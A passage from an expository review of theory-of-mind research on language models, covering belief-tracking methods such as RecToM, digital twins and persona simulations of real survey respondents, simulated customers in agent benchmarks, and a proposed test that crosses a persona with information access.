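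The program reads one sentence at a time. It updates the true graph, works out who witnessed the change, and then updates only the belief graphs that involve only witnesses. For *n* people and beliefs up to order *m*, it needs *n*ᵐ belief graphs, so Ana, Ben and Carla need nine for second-order questions. (What Ben thinks Ben believes counts as what Ben believes.) When the deadline moves, the program updates the four graphs that involve only Ben and Carla and leaves Friday in the five that involve Ana.

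SymbolicToM answers "Where does Bob think Alice will look for the celery?" by selecting the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes and retrieving the story sentences behind it. It then gives a language model those sentences with the question "Where is the celery?", so the model never gets a question about beliefs. In 2023, this raised GPT-4's score from 58% to 100% on stories that joined two false-belief episodes.

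SymbolicToM treats everyone in the same place as a witness, which suits stories in which characters move objects but not stories in which they tell each other things. When Lei and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4 on Hi-ToM, where characters also talk in private and deceive each other, it scored 69.8%, below the 77.8% GPT-5.4 scored by reasoning step by step.

*Who Knows What* (2026) describes a broader move from filtering a story once to tracking observations and beliefs over time. Zhang mentions two role-play systems from 2026 that apply a similar idea to memory. ReverieMem labels each fact in a novel with the characters who can see it, so that each character retrieves only the facts that character can see. MENTOR keeps a separate memory for each role.

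### Building one perspective inside another

Lei and colleagues' own method, RecToM, handles nested beliefs recursively. The model first turns each sentence into simple facts, and code adds them up into a state of the world after every event. The model then judges which states and events a character could observe. Where a state is hidden, the character keeps their previous belief, revised by any event they did observe. With *s*ₜ for the state after event *t*, *e*ₜ for the event if the character observed it, and *b*ₜ for the character's belief,

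*b*ₜ = *s*ₜ if the character can observe the state, and otherwise *b*ₜ = update(*b*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

For a second-order question, RecToM builds the second person's perspective from the first person's, not from the full story. Suppose Carla texts Ana that the date has moved from Friday to Wednesday but doesn't tell Ben, and someone asks what Ben thinks Ana will tell the client. RecToM first builds Ben's perspective, which leaves out the text message. It then works out what Ana could have observed within that perspective, and gets Friday. Filtering the full story only for what Ana knows would keep the message and lead to the wrong answer, Wednesday.

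Lei and colleagues tested RecToM on 400 questions from Hi-ToM and 324 belief questions from FANToM. They also tried two altered versions, one in which the model did the code's updating and one that kept only a list of observed events, with no record of states. Accuracy in % was:

| Method | GPT-5.4, Hi-ToM | GPT-5.4, FANToM | Gemma-4-26B, Hi-ToM | Gemma-4-26B, FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8 | 88.0 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
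| SimToM | 89.8 | 93.2 | 83.8 | 75.3 |
| RecToM | 100.0 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 86.1 |
| RecToM, model does the updating | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 85.2 |
| RecToM, no record of states | 93.0 | 94.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 |

The perfect score is not evidence of fourth-order reasoning, because You and colleagues found that very few of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions require four separate levels. RecToM also uses about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for step-by-step reasoning. Its remaining errors on FANToM include the familiar mistake of assuming that someone who heard only the end of a conversation had heard all of it.

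### Which part of the system takes the perspective

If outside software decides what a character can know, the software has arguably taken the perspective and the model has only acted the part. Jeon and Lee make a similar point with the Stroop test, in which people see the word "blue" printed in red and have to name the colour of the ink. Someone who first changes the word to "red" will answer correctly without having to ignore anything. In their view, hiding events from the model likewise avoids the need for self-control.

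For the character view, this argument is largely right. The program determines what Mira could hear and removes the rest. When a companion asks Qwen3.5-9B, as Mira, what she has learned, it answers that the others haven't shared their findings. Any reader of the shortened scene could give the same answer. The argument also fits GPT-3.5's score of 96% on stories filtered by people, since an old model had little trouble with false beliefs once someone else had removed what the character missed.

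The argument is weaker for SimToM, where the software only carries text from one call to the next. The model determines what Ana knows, though with rules that people wrote. RecToM also relies on rules from the task about who can observe what, but the models did almost as well when they updated the record themselves, so its code contributes little judgment. Removing the record lowered their scores more, by between 4 and 11 points on Hi-ToM. The benefit seems to come more from having a place to keep track of beliefs than from having a program do the reasoning.

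"Only the acting" also leaves out the other half of perspective-taking, which is filling in what the person knows and wants. The shortened transcript contains Friday, but the model still has to work out whether Ana would promise it. Whatever decides who had access should therefore get credit for setting aside what the character doesn't know, and the model should get credit for any filling in. A game developer who wants a character to keep a secret doesn't need to separate the two. The distinction matters when testing whether the model has theory of mind, because a score obtained with the character view describes the whole system.

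Filtering also removes information that an assistant may need. A model that receives only Ana's view can answer as she would, but it can't notice that she is about to give the client the wrong date. To warn her, an assistant has to compare the date she believes with the true one, so it needs both Friday and Wednesday and must track which one she believes. SymbolicToM's separate graph of the true state would make that comparison possible, but SimToM's second call can't make it because it receives only Ana's view.

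### When access is unknown or the perspective is missing

The character view depends on a correct record of who had access to what. Programmers create that record for a game, but an office has only incomplete records. The transcript shows when Ana left the call, but not whether she later read the minutes or overheard Ben in the corridor. Even someone who stayed to the end may have missed something while answering email. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their rule, since a person who is "in the USA" doesn't witness everything that happens there.

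They also found that people disagree with simple access rules for sensible reasons. In one ToMi template, an object is in a basket, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver, still in the yard, moves the object. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. 80% of people agreed when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% agreed when he moved an apple to the pantry, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan would have seen the apple arrive.

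Removing text also can't supply knowledge that was never in it, such as an email from the client to Ana. RecToM makes this limit explicit by treating any fact missing from a character's final state as false. It also assumes that beliefs stay the same until the character observes something new, so it can't represent an Ana who begins to doubt the Friday date on her own. Filtering the input doesn't remove what the model learned in training, either.

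A model could try to infer the missing part of the perspective. *Think Twice* describes an informal test of this on 30 questions about everyday situations. In one, a blogger wonders why a romantic interest hasn't replied to a message. When asked for the romantic interest's perspective, GPT-3.5 suggested that they might have been busy with schoolwork, which the post had mentioned only in passing, and this led to the right answer. In other cases it misread the situation, and once it based a detailed perspective on a premise that wasn't in the text. *Think Twice* doesn't count these errors, and newer models may make fewer of them. They are also harder to catch than filtering errors, because a reader can check a list of selected events against the transcript but can't check a guess about what Ana had in mind that way.

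## Personas as predictions of particular people

We can confirm a guess about what Ana had in mind by asking her, but not by reading a transcript. Researchers have run this kind of check on a large scale with surveys. They give a language model a description of a real person, have it answer new questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. These studies mainly test how well the model infers what the person thinks. They rarely give it a fact that the person doesn't know and that it must set aside.

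Descriptions help models predict how a group will answer much more than how any one member will. This is partly because models tend to give typical and well-informed answers, and partly because most descriptions leave out much of what decides a person's answer.

### Digital twins and their originals

A digital twin is a model prompted with one real person's data in order to predict that person's answers. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building twins of over 2,000 Americans. Participants spent an average of 145 minutes each answering more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. In a first test, the twins' answers were 72% accurate, but the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. The test didn't compare the twins with simpler personas.

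Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and main measures in advance. In all, 1,784 people took part. Each person's twin, GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's full record of about 128,000 characters, answered the same questions.

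They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the response scale:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across people, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins that give higher answers. The averages were:

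| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The difference in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts is small enough to be due to chance. Even a model given no information about the person did almost as well. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score.

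The full record helped tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is near zero

Suppose five people say how likely they are to share a news article, on a scale from 1 to 7. One set of twins gives almost everyone the same typical answer. Another set puts the people in the right order but always answers two points too low. These numbers are made up:

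| | Person's answer | Typical twin | Low twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| David | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ella | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

The typical twins are more accurate, but their answers are useless for predicting who is likelier to share the article. A newspaper looking for its keenest readers would do much better with the low twins.

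Something similar happened with one of the real outcomes, how strongly people felt a lack of control. Giving the twins the full record instead of the demographic facts made them much better at ranking people, raising the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56. But their predictions got only slightly closer to what each person said, with accuracy rising from 0.89 to 0.91.

The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the weak results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The highest correlation in any set-up was 0.23, with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

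### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five:

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes |
| Stereotyping | On average, twins with the full record were 0.13 of the scale away from personas with only demographic facts, but 0.25 away from the real people |
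| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, unlike the people they stood for |

Insufficient individuation and stereotyping together flatten groups. Differences between members of a group shrink, and more of what remains follows demographic lines.

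The stereotyping figures are weaker evidence than they look. Two sets of answers from the same model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a person's, partly because people are inconsistent. The full record also includes the 14 demographic facts, so some similarity between the two sets is inevitable. The near-tie in accuracy is better evidence that the twins made little use of the rest of the record.

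Peng and colleagues point out that hyper-rationality resembles the curse of knowledge. Even when a person's record shows a poor score on a numeracy test, the model can still do the sums.

The models' training data also includes published psychology. Twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. A twin that reproduces a famous result may therefore be repeating published findings, so success on well-known experiments is poor evidence that it can predict people.

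### How much a description can tell

Poor predictions could mean that the model uses the description badly or that the description contains too little information. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) first examined the descriptions without a language model. They took ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and used regression to calculate how much of the variation in the ratings persona variables could explain. In most datasets, the persona variables were basic demographics such as age and gender, though a few also covered attitudes or habits.

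Persona variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, and less than 10% in nine of the ten sets. Differences between the texts usually explained far more. In a similar analysis by Hu and Collier of how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, demographics, attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variance. Knowing who someone is can therefore be much more useful for predicting their vote than for predicting whether they will find an email rude.

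They then gave personas to six language models on four of the labelling tasks. The gains were small, and some models got worse. GPT-4's predictions of toxicity ratings explained 56% of the variance without a persona and 53% with one. On a set of survey questions, personas helped more when the persona variables were more closely related to the answers. On these questions, the best model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Models can apparently make decent use of relevant personal information, but most of the labelling data contained little of it.

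The regressions assumed straight-line relationships and ignored combinations of traits, such as being both young and religious, so persona variables may explain somewhat more than these figures suggest.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar check on their much longer records by training XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, to predict answers to each new question from the full records. Unlike the twins, XGBoost learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, and they needed nobody to answer the new question first, which makes their weak correlation look more respectable. XGBoost's low correlation also suggests that over 500 answers about a person contain surprisingly little about what that person will say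 on a different subject.

A shorter persona leaves out much more. In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 300 questions like "Would you form a band with me?" that characters in the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* ask each other. The answer to each is a choice that depends on the character's personality, tastes or past. Annotators knew the age and gender of the person answering and their relationship to the person asking, and listed up to five missing traits that could decide the answer. They listed 3.5 per question on average. That number depends on the limit of five and on the annotators' judgment, since only 59% of one annotator's traits matched another's.

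A model can follow such a persona faithfully and still give the opposite of the person's answer. The prompt "You are Ana, a cautious project manager" leaves out whether Ana adds a day's margin when she talks to clients. Su and colleagues propose having the model identify the missing traits first, so that someone can supply them. They found that current models can identify missing traits to a useful extent.

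### Whether richer personas grow more alike

The obvious remedy is a longer description. In June 2026, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, argued that this often backfires. They built personas from age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about matters such as advertising and lifestyle. They averaged the numbers in the model's last layer over each persona's answers, which gave one long list of numbers per persona, and measured the distance between every pair of lists. For personas *i* and *j* with lists *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ, the distance is

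*D*ᵢⱼ = ‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖

If extra detail made personas more distinct, the average distance should grow. It shrank instead:

| Persona | Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct | Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Plus education | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Plus decision style | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Plus background | 5.9 | 6.4 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this persona manifold collapse. The collapse was weaker in base models. In Qwen's base version, the average distance fell from 9.1 to 6.0.

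The raw distance between averaged activations is a doubtful measure because it doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in behaviour. Two personas could be close by this measure and still choose different answers, since a small change in the last layer can change a word. Averaging may also produce some of the shrinkage, because averages over longer answers tend to lie closer together and richer personas may well give longer answers.

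The distance is also sensitive to formatting. Rewriting a 12-token table as a 15-token description with the same attributes raised the average distance on Qwen-72B from 9.9 to 14.6. Long descriptions of those attributes didn't bring the personas closer together, so length alone doesn't explain the collapse. But if formatting can change the distance by almost half, a fall from 14.4 to 5.9 is hard to interpret.

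The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The results table gives 5.9 for the richest personas on Qwen-72B, but a figure caption gives 9.79 for what appears to be the same level and mentions a fifth level that isn't in the table.

A group of simulated people, each given only an age and a gender, predicted whether marketing emails would get high or low engagement with 70.0% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for detailed customer profiles written by GPT-5.2. For companies' tweets, the averages were 61.8% and 52.7%. Profiles defined for particular brands scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

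This is evidence that detail doesn't automatically help, but it has little bearing on digital twins. The detailed profiles described imagined ideal customers, who may be unlike the people who open the emails. A group that varies in age and gender may represent the real audience better because it is broader. The personas were also used to predict the reaction of a crowd, not of any particular person. In a separate test on tweets, changing only the length and format of the personas moved accuracy between 53.8% and 63.7%, a range as large as the gap the experimenters wanted to explain.

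Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested more directly for flattening. For pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, they checked whether the matching personas disagreed most where the real groups did. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, so the personas mostly failed to preserve the pattern. Choosing only pairs with large disagreements makes a high correlation harder to reach, because the size of the disagreement varies less across pairs, but a faithful simulation should not produce so many negative correlations.

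### Interviews and relative accuracy

The best-known evidence in favour of simulating individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their lives and views. A language model then received each person's whole transcript and answered as that person when given questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

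According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the simulations replicated people's answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own. This is a relative accuracy, which divides the model's accuracy by the person's consistency when they take the same survey again two weeks later:

relative accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share of answers the person repeats

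Someone who repeats 80% of their answers, and whose simulation matches 68% of them, has a relative accuracy of 85%. Dividing in this way is reasonable, because no model should have to predict answers that the person wouldn't give twice. But it also makes every score look higher, including those of very simple personas. Park and colleagues published a revised version in November 2026 with these results, in which people repeated 79.5% of their own answers:

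| What the model received | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Agents given only demographic facts reach 76% accuracy, which is the right baseline for the well-known 85% reached with interviews. The nine-point gain from an interview is still far larger than the gain from the full record for the digital twins.

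Differences between the two projects could account for this. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues counted only exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which favours a model that always picks a middling answer. The survey also asks about long-standing attitudes that probably come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life, whereas many of the twins' questions were new and about topics such as luxury goods or privacy.

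The original interview study also reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but it calculated them across questions for each person. Almost everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others, so a model can score well on that measure by predicting the common answers, without using any information about the individual. Correlating across people for each question removes this advantage.

The interviews also reduced flattening. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including answers that vary too little and opinions that follow ideology too closely. Combining interviews with survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic personas and real people. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park explains that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models rely less often on generalisations about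 race. But neither interviews nor survey answers improved predictions of what people did in economic games with real money, where the simulations remained too rational.

### Stable attitudes and well-chosen attributes

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dutch panel to show more clearly where personal information helps. Models received people's background and their survey answers from before 2023, then predicted the same people's later answers. The study sampled 500 people for each of two prediction tasks and used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

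On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly without any personal information, and 53.1% with a summary of the person and the most relevant earlier answers. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 53.6%. The gain was much larger for predictions about whole groups. The distance between GPT-5.4's simulated distribution of answers and the real one, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 0.53 to 0.31.

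A model can predict how many people in a group hold an opinion and still be wrong about which people hold it. If 60 of 100 people support a policy, a model that labels 60 of the 100 as supporters at random gets the total exactly right but classifies only about 52 people correctly. That may be good enough for researchers who want the total, but it is not good enough for a company that wants to know what one customer thinks.

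The simulated groups came closest to the real ones on family, politics, values and religion. They did worst on leisure, personality and social integration, which depend more on someone's own experience. Jia and colleagues also clustered both the people and the personas by how similar their answers were. The two sets of clusters hardly agreed, so the personas had lost much of the pattern that connects one person's answers.

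The choice of facts in a persona also matters. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues limited each persona to five attributes and compared ways of choosing them. They used four American and German surveys and six open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Choosing the five survey answers most strongly correlated with the target question worked best. Asking the language model which attributes mattered worked less well, and the model's choices often changed from one run to the next.

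So a model may be poor at identifying what information it needs about someone, even if it can use that information once it has it. Finding the best attributes also requires real answers to the target question, or to one like it, which suits a researcher extending an old survey better than one asking something new.

Fröhling and colleagues found that personas did better on questions that divide people, while Jia and colleagues found them most accurate when people mostly agree. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the teams measured different things. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, matching individuals is easy, and the model's default answer is often right already. On a divisive question, a single default can't reproduce the spread of opinion, so personas can improve the group result more. Fröhling and colleagues did not measure whether personas assign the right opinion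 to the right person.

### Models trained on human behaviour

Researchers can also change the model, not just the prompt. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that most studies have used only a small fraction of the available methods for improving simulations. One of its examples is a version of Llama-3.1-70B, now known as Centaur, that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models did. Another example is GPT-4, which had no such training and predicted 91% of the variation in average experimental effects, after an adjustment for measurement error.

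The GPT-4 result fits the pattern of better predictions for groups than for individuals, because an average effect is the difference between two groups. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, although Centaur had looked more promising for predicting individuals. Centaur's older base model or the unfamiliar format of the questions may have been the cause.

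Park and colleagues got the strongest result for individual prediction in any of these studies by training an open-weight model on other participants' self-reports and those participants' answers to the target questions. The model reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey, or 95% of people's own consistency, and closed a median of 69.3% of the gap in the eight distortions. But like XGBoost, it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, so someone has to survey real people first. The result doesn't show how well the model would predict answers to a new question.

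### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers also use personas to test AI agents. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, a language model plays an airline passenger or a shopper with a particular problem. The agent has to solve it within company rules, and a program checks whether the right changes appear in the company's database.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in 165 tasks with 451 real people and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models made its job easier, and with some of them it succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks, so a developer who relied on those simulators would overestimate the agent by as much as 14 points.

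The simulated customers behaved differently in ways that probably helped the agent. GPT-4o is a typical example:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People often gave a vague first message and let the agent ask for details, whereas simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers straight away. Those details were in the simulators' prompts, and they used them as freely as open-weight models use facts their characters don't know. People also complained more when things went wrong. The counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and patterns, but that matters little for a difference as large as 29% against 1%.

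Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to simulate users or behave like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user.

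The experimenters also tried to fix the problem with a better persona prompt, which described their findings about real customers to GPT-5-mini. In a test on 50 tasks, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with people. This small trial suggests that a list of human traits is a poor substitute for knowing how people combine them, though it can't show that prompting will never work.

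The human comparison also has limits. The participants were playing a role too, with instructions describing the customer's problem, and someone who has really lost a booking might be less patient. Most of the participants were English speakers in the United States.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in τ-bench's shopping tasks. Changing the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulated customers made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. They were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent that does well with simulated customers may serve these speakers worse than its score suggests.

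## Tests that tell perspective-taking from role-play

Comparing simulated people with real ones shows how closely a model's answers match theirs, but not whether the model took their perspective. Suppose a model is simulating Ana, who missed a change of deadline. It might tell the client, "Friday, but let me check with the team," whether it worked out what she knows or only played her character. To tell the two apart, a test has to vary Ana's knowledge and her character separately.

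### What a valid test requires

Psychologists have had similar trouble with tests for people. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria, which *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* summarises. The task must involve attributing mental states to someone else (the mentalizing criterion), and participants must keep that person's mental state apart from their own (the non-merging criterion).

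According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories meet both criteria. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test does not meet both, because people choose a word to describe the look in someone's eyes and can pass by recognising and categorising expressions. By the same reasoning, asking a model how a cautious project manager talks to clients does not test theory of mind, because the model can answer from how such people usually talk.

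The non-merging criterion requires a test to check whether the model can keep what it knows separate from what someone else knows. The input therefore has to include the fact that the other person lacks. Suppose a deadline has changed, and the model is asked which date someone who hasn't heard about the change would give. If a program deletes the new deadline from the input first, the model can pass by reporting the only date it has.

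Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, set similar requirements. The character's understanding must differ from the model's in a way that a learned sequence of behaviour can't explain, and the model must not be able to find the answer just by noticing what changed. They also point out that theory of mind presupposes some similarity between oneself and others, which we can't assume between a person and a language model.

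Ana's story alone doesn't fully satisfy these requirements. A simple program could answer correctly without representing any beliefs, by giving the last date mentioned while Ana was on the call.

### Matching answers and matching computation

Whether that program has theory of mind depends on the definition. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement about language models to two meanings of "having" theory of mind, behaviour-matching and computation-matching. Suppose a person uses a process *f* to infer a mental state *M* from someone's actions, and a model uses *f*′ to infer *M*′. Behaviour-matching requires the model to give the same answer as the person (*M* = *M*′), and computation-matching requires it to use the same process (*f* = *f*′).

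A language model could give the same answers as people on theory of mind tests without reaching them in the same way. Similarly, a program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, as long as the table contains the numbers. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns matching answers. Most of the evidence against it comes from altered stories, which researchers designed to show that the models reach those answers differently from people. Both sides could therefore be right, since they are mostly testing different things.

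The distinction also helps with a dilemma that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to Michal Kosinski. Either the tests are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. Hu and colleagues reject this choice with an example from the mirror test. In that test, touching a red dot on one's forehead counts as a sign of recognising one's reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be informative about children.

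*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) suggests that models can pass current benchmarks without simulating mental states. It reports on models trained on theory-of-mind tasks with reinforcement learning. Models with 7 billion parameters learned to write out readable reasoning about beliefs. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning became short and less meaningful. Short written reasoning is only weak evidence that a model isn't simulating mental states, since it can also track beliefs in its activations without writing about them.

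Patterns in behaviour can reveal something about the process behind it. Sohail and colleagues fitted four mathematical models to each player's choices in the inspection game. One assumes that the player learns which actions are rewarded without representing the opponent. Another assumes that the player predicts the opponent from past moves, and a third that the player also anticipates how the opponent will react to them. The fourth assumes no learning during the game. The third model fitted people's choices best. This is better evidence of mentalizing than a good score, though a different process could still produce similar choices.

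A good score isn't enough to show perspective-taking. In one study, making Gemini 2.0 Flash predict its opponent's move before choosing its own raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less than half the time.

Ackerman looked for load effects, in which performance changes with how much a model has to keep track of. Models showed these effects in tasks about what others know, which suggests that they were tracking others' knowledge as they went along. Reasoning models didn't show them in a task about their own knowledge, so they may have solved it in some other way.

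Hu and colleagues think tests should examine the computation behind a model's answers. But psychologists still disagree about whether people understand other minds by using a theory, a simulation or direct associations, so nobody can say exactly which computation a model should match. A more modest test can check whether a model's answers change when Ana's knowledge changes and stay the same when only her manner changes.

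### Crossing persona with information access

The deadline story can serve as such a test. The experimenter describes Ana as either cautious or blunt. In the transcript, she either leaves before Ben and Carla move the deadline from Friday to Wednesday or stays and hears the change. Each scene has four versions, one for each combination of Ana's persona and her access to the new deadline.

*OpenToM* (2024) already varies its characters' personality traits and preferences, which shape what they intend and do. In the deadline story, however, the trait must not affect the date, so that any effect counts as an error. The description should therefore say that Ana always tells clients the date she has in mind. Otherwise, a model could reasonably have cautious Ana add a day's margin. Traditional tests often leave such information out. *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, from CRAE,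 an autism research centre in London, argues that these tests therefore measure only how well people read strangers' minds.

The model receives the full transcript in every version, along with one of four requests:

- **Belief:** When does Ana think the work is due?
- **Prediction:** Which date will Ana give the client?
- **Spoken line:** You are Ana. The client asks when the work will arrive. What do you say?
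- **Action:** You are Ana's assistant. The client is about to call her. Do you send her a message first, and what does it say?

Each request needs its own conversation. Aoshima and Akiyama warn that the order of questions can change a model's answers, and a question about Ana's belief would cue the model to account for that belief when it later speaks as her.

The table shows what three imaginary systems would do. One only plays the role, one answers from everything it sees, and one takes Ana's perspective.

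| Request | Ana | Only plays the role | Answers from everything | Takes the perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or prediction | Left early | Friday | Wednesday | Friday |
| Belief or prediction | Stayed | Friday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Line, cautious Ana | Left early | "Friday, but let me check." | "Wednesday, but let me check." | "Friday, but let me check." |
| Line, cautious Ana | Stayed | "Friday, but let me check." | "Wednesday, but let me check." | "Wednesday, but let me check." |
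| Line, blunt Ana | Left early | "Friday." | "Wednesday." | "Friday." |
| Line, blunt Ana | Stayed | "Friday." | "Wednesday." | "Wednesday." |
| Action | Left early | Messages only a cautious Ana | No message | Sends her the new date |
| Action | Stayed | Messages only a cautious Ana | No message | No message |

The role player ignores who heard what. In this example it always picks the first date the team agreed on, but another role player might always pick a different one. The system that answers from all the information it has treats Ana as having that information too, so it has no reason to message her.

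If the test included only the scenes where Ana left early, the role player would get full marks on the belief, the prediction and the spoken line. Rating how well each system plays its part wouldn't tell them apart either, since all three sound equally cautious or blunt.

### Scoring an invented model

Real models fall between these systems, so the scoring has to show how close a model is to each one. All the results in the following example are invented.

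A researcher tests a model on 100 scenes. Each scene has a twin in which the lab closes a day earlier and the deadline moves to Tuesday instead of Wednesday. Each combination of persona and access therefore produces 200 spoken lines. The table gives the share of lines that name the scene's own new date, the share that name the twin's, and the share that contain a hedge such as "let me check".

| Ana | New date | Twin's date | Hedge |
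|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, left early | 30% | 2% | 85% |
| Blunt, left early | 40% | 4% | 15% |
| Cautious, stayed | 88% | 0% | 75% |
| Blunt, stayed | 96% | 0% | 5% |

The effect of access is how much more often the model names the new date when Ana heard it:

(88 + 96) / 2 − (30 + 40) / 2 = 92 − 35 = 57 points

The effect of persona on hedging is the difference between cautious and blunt Ana:

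(85 + 75) / 2 − (15 + 5) / 2 = 80 − 10 = 70 points

Net use covers only the lines in which Ana left early, and subtracts the twin's date to remove guesses:

[(30 − 2) + (40 − 4)] / 2 = 32 points

Permitted use, the share of lines that name the new date when Ana heard it, is (88 + 96) / 2 = 92%.

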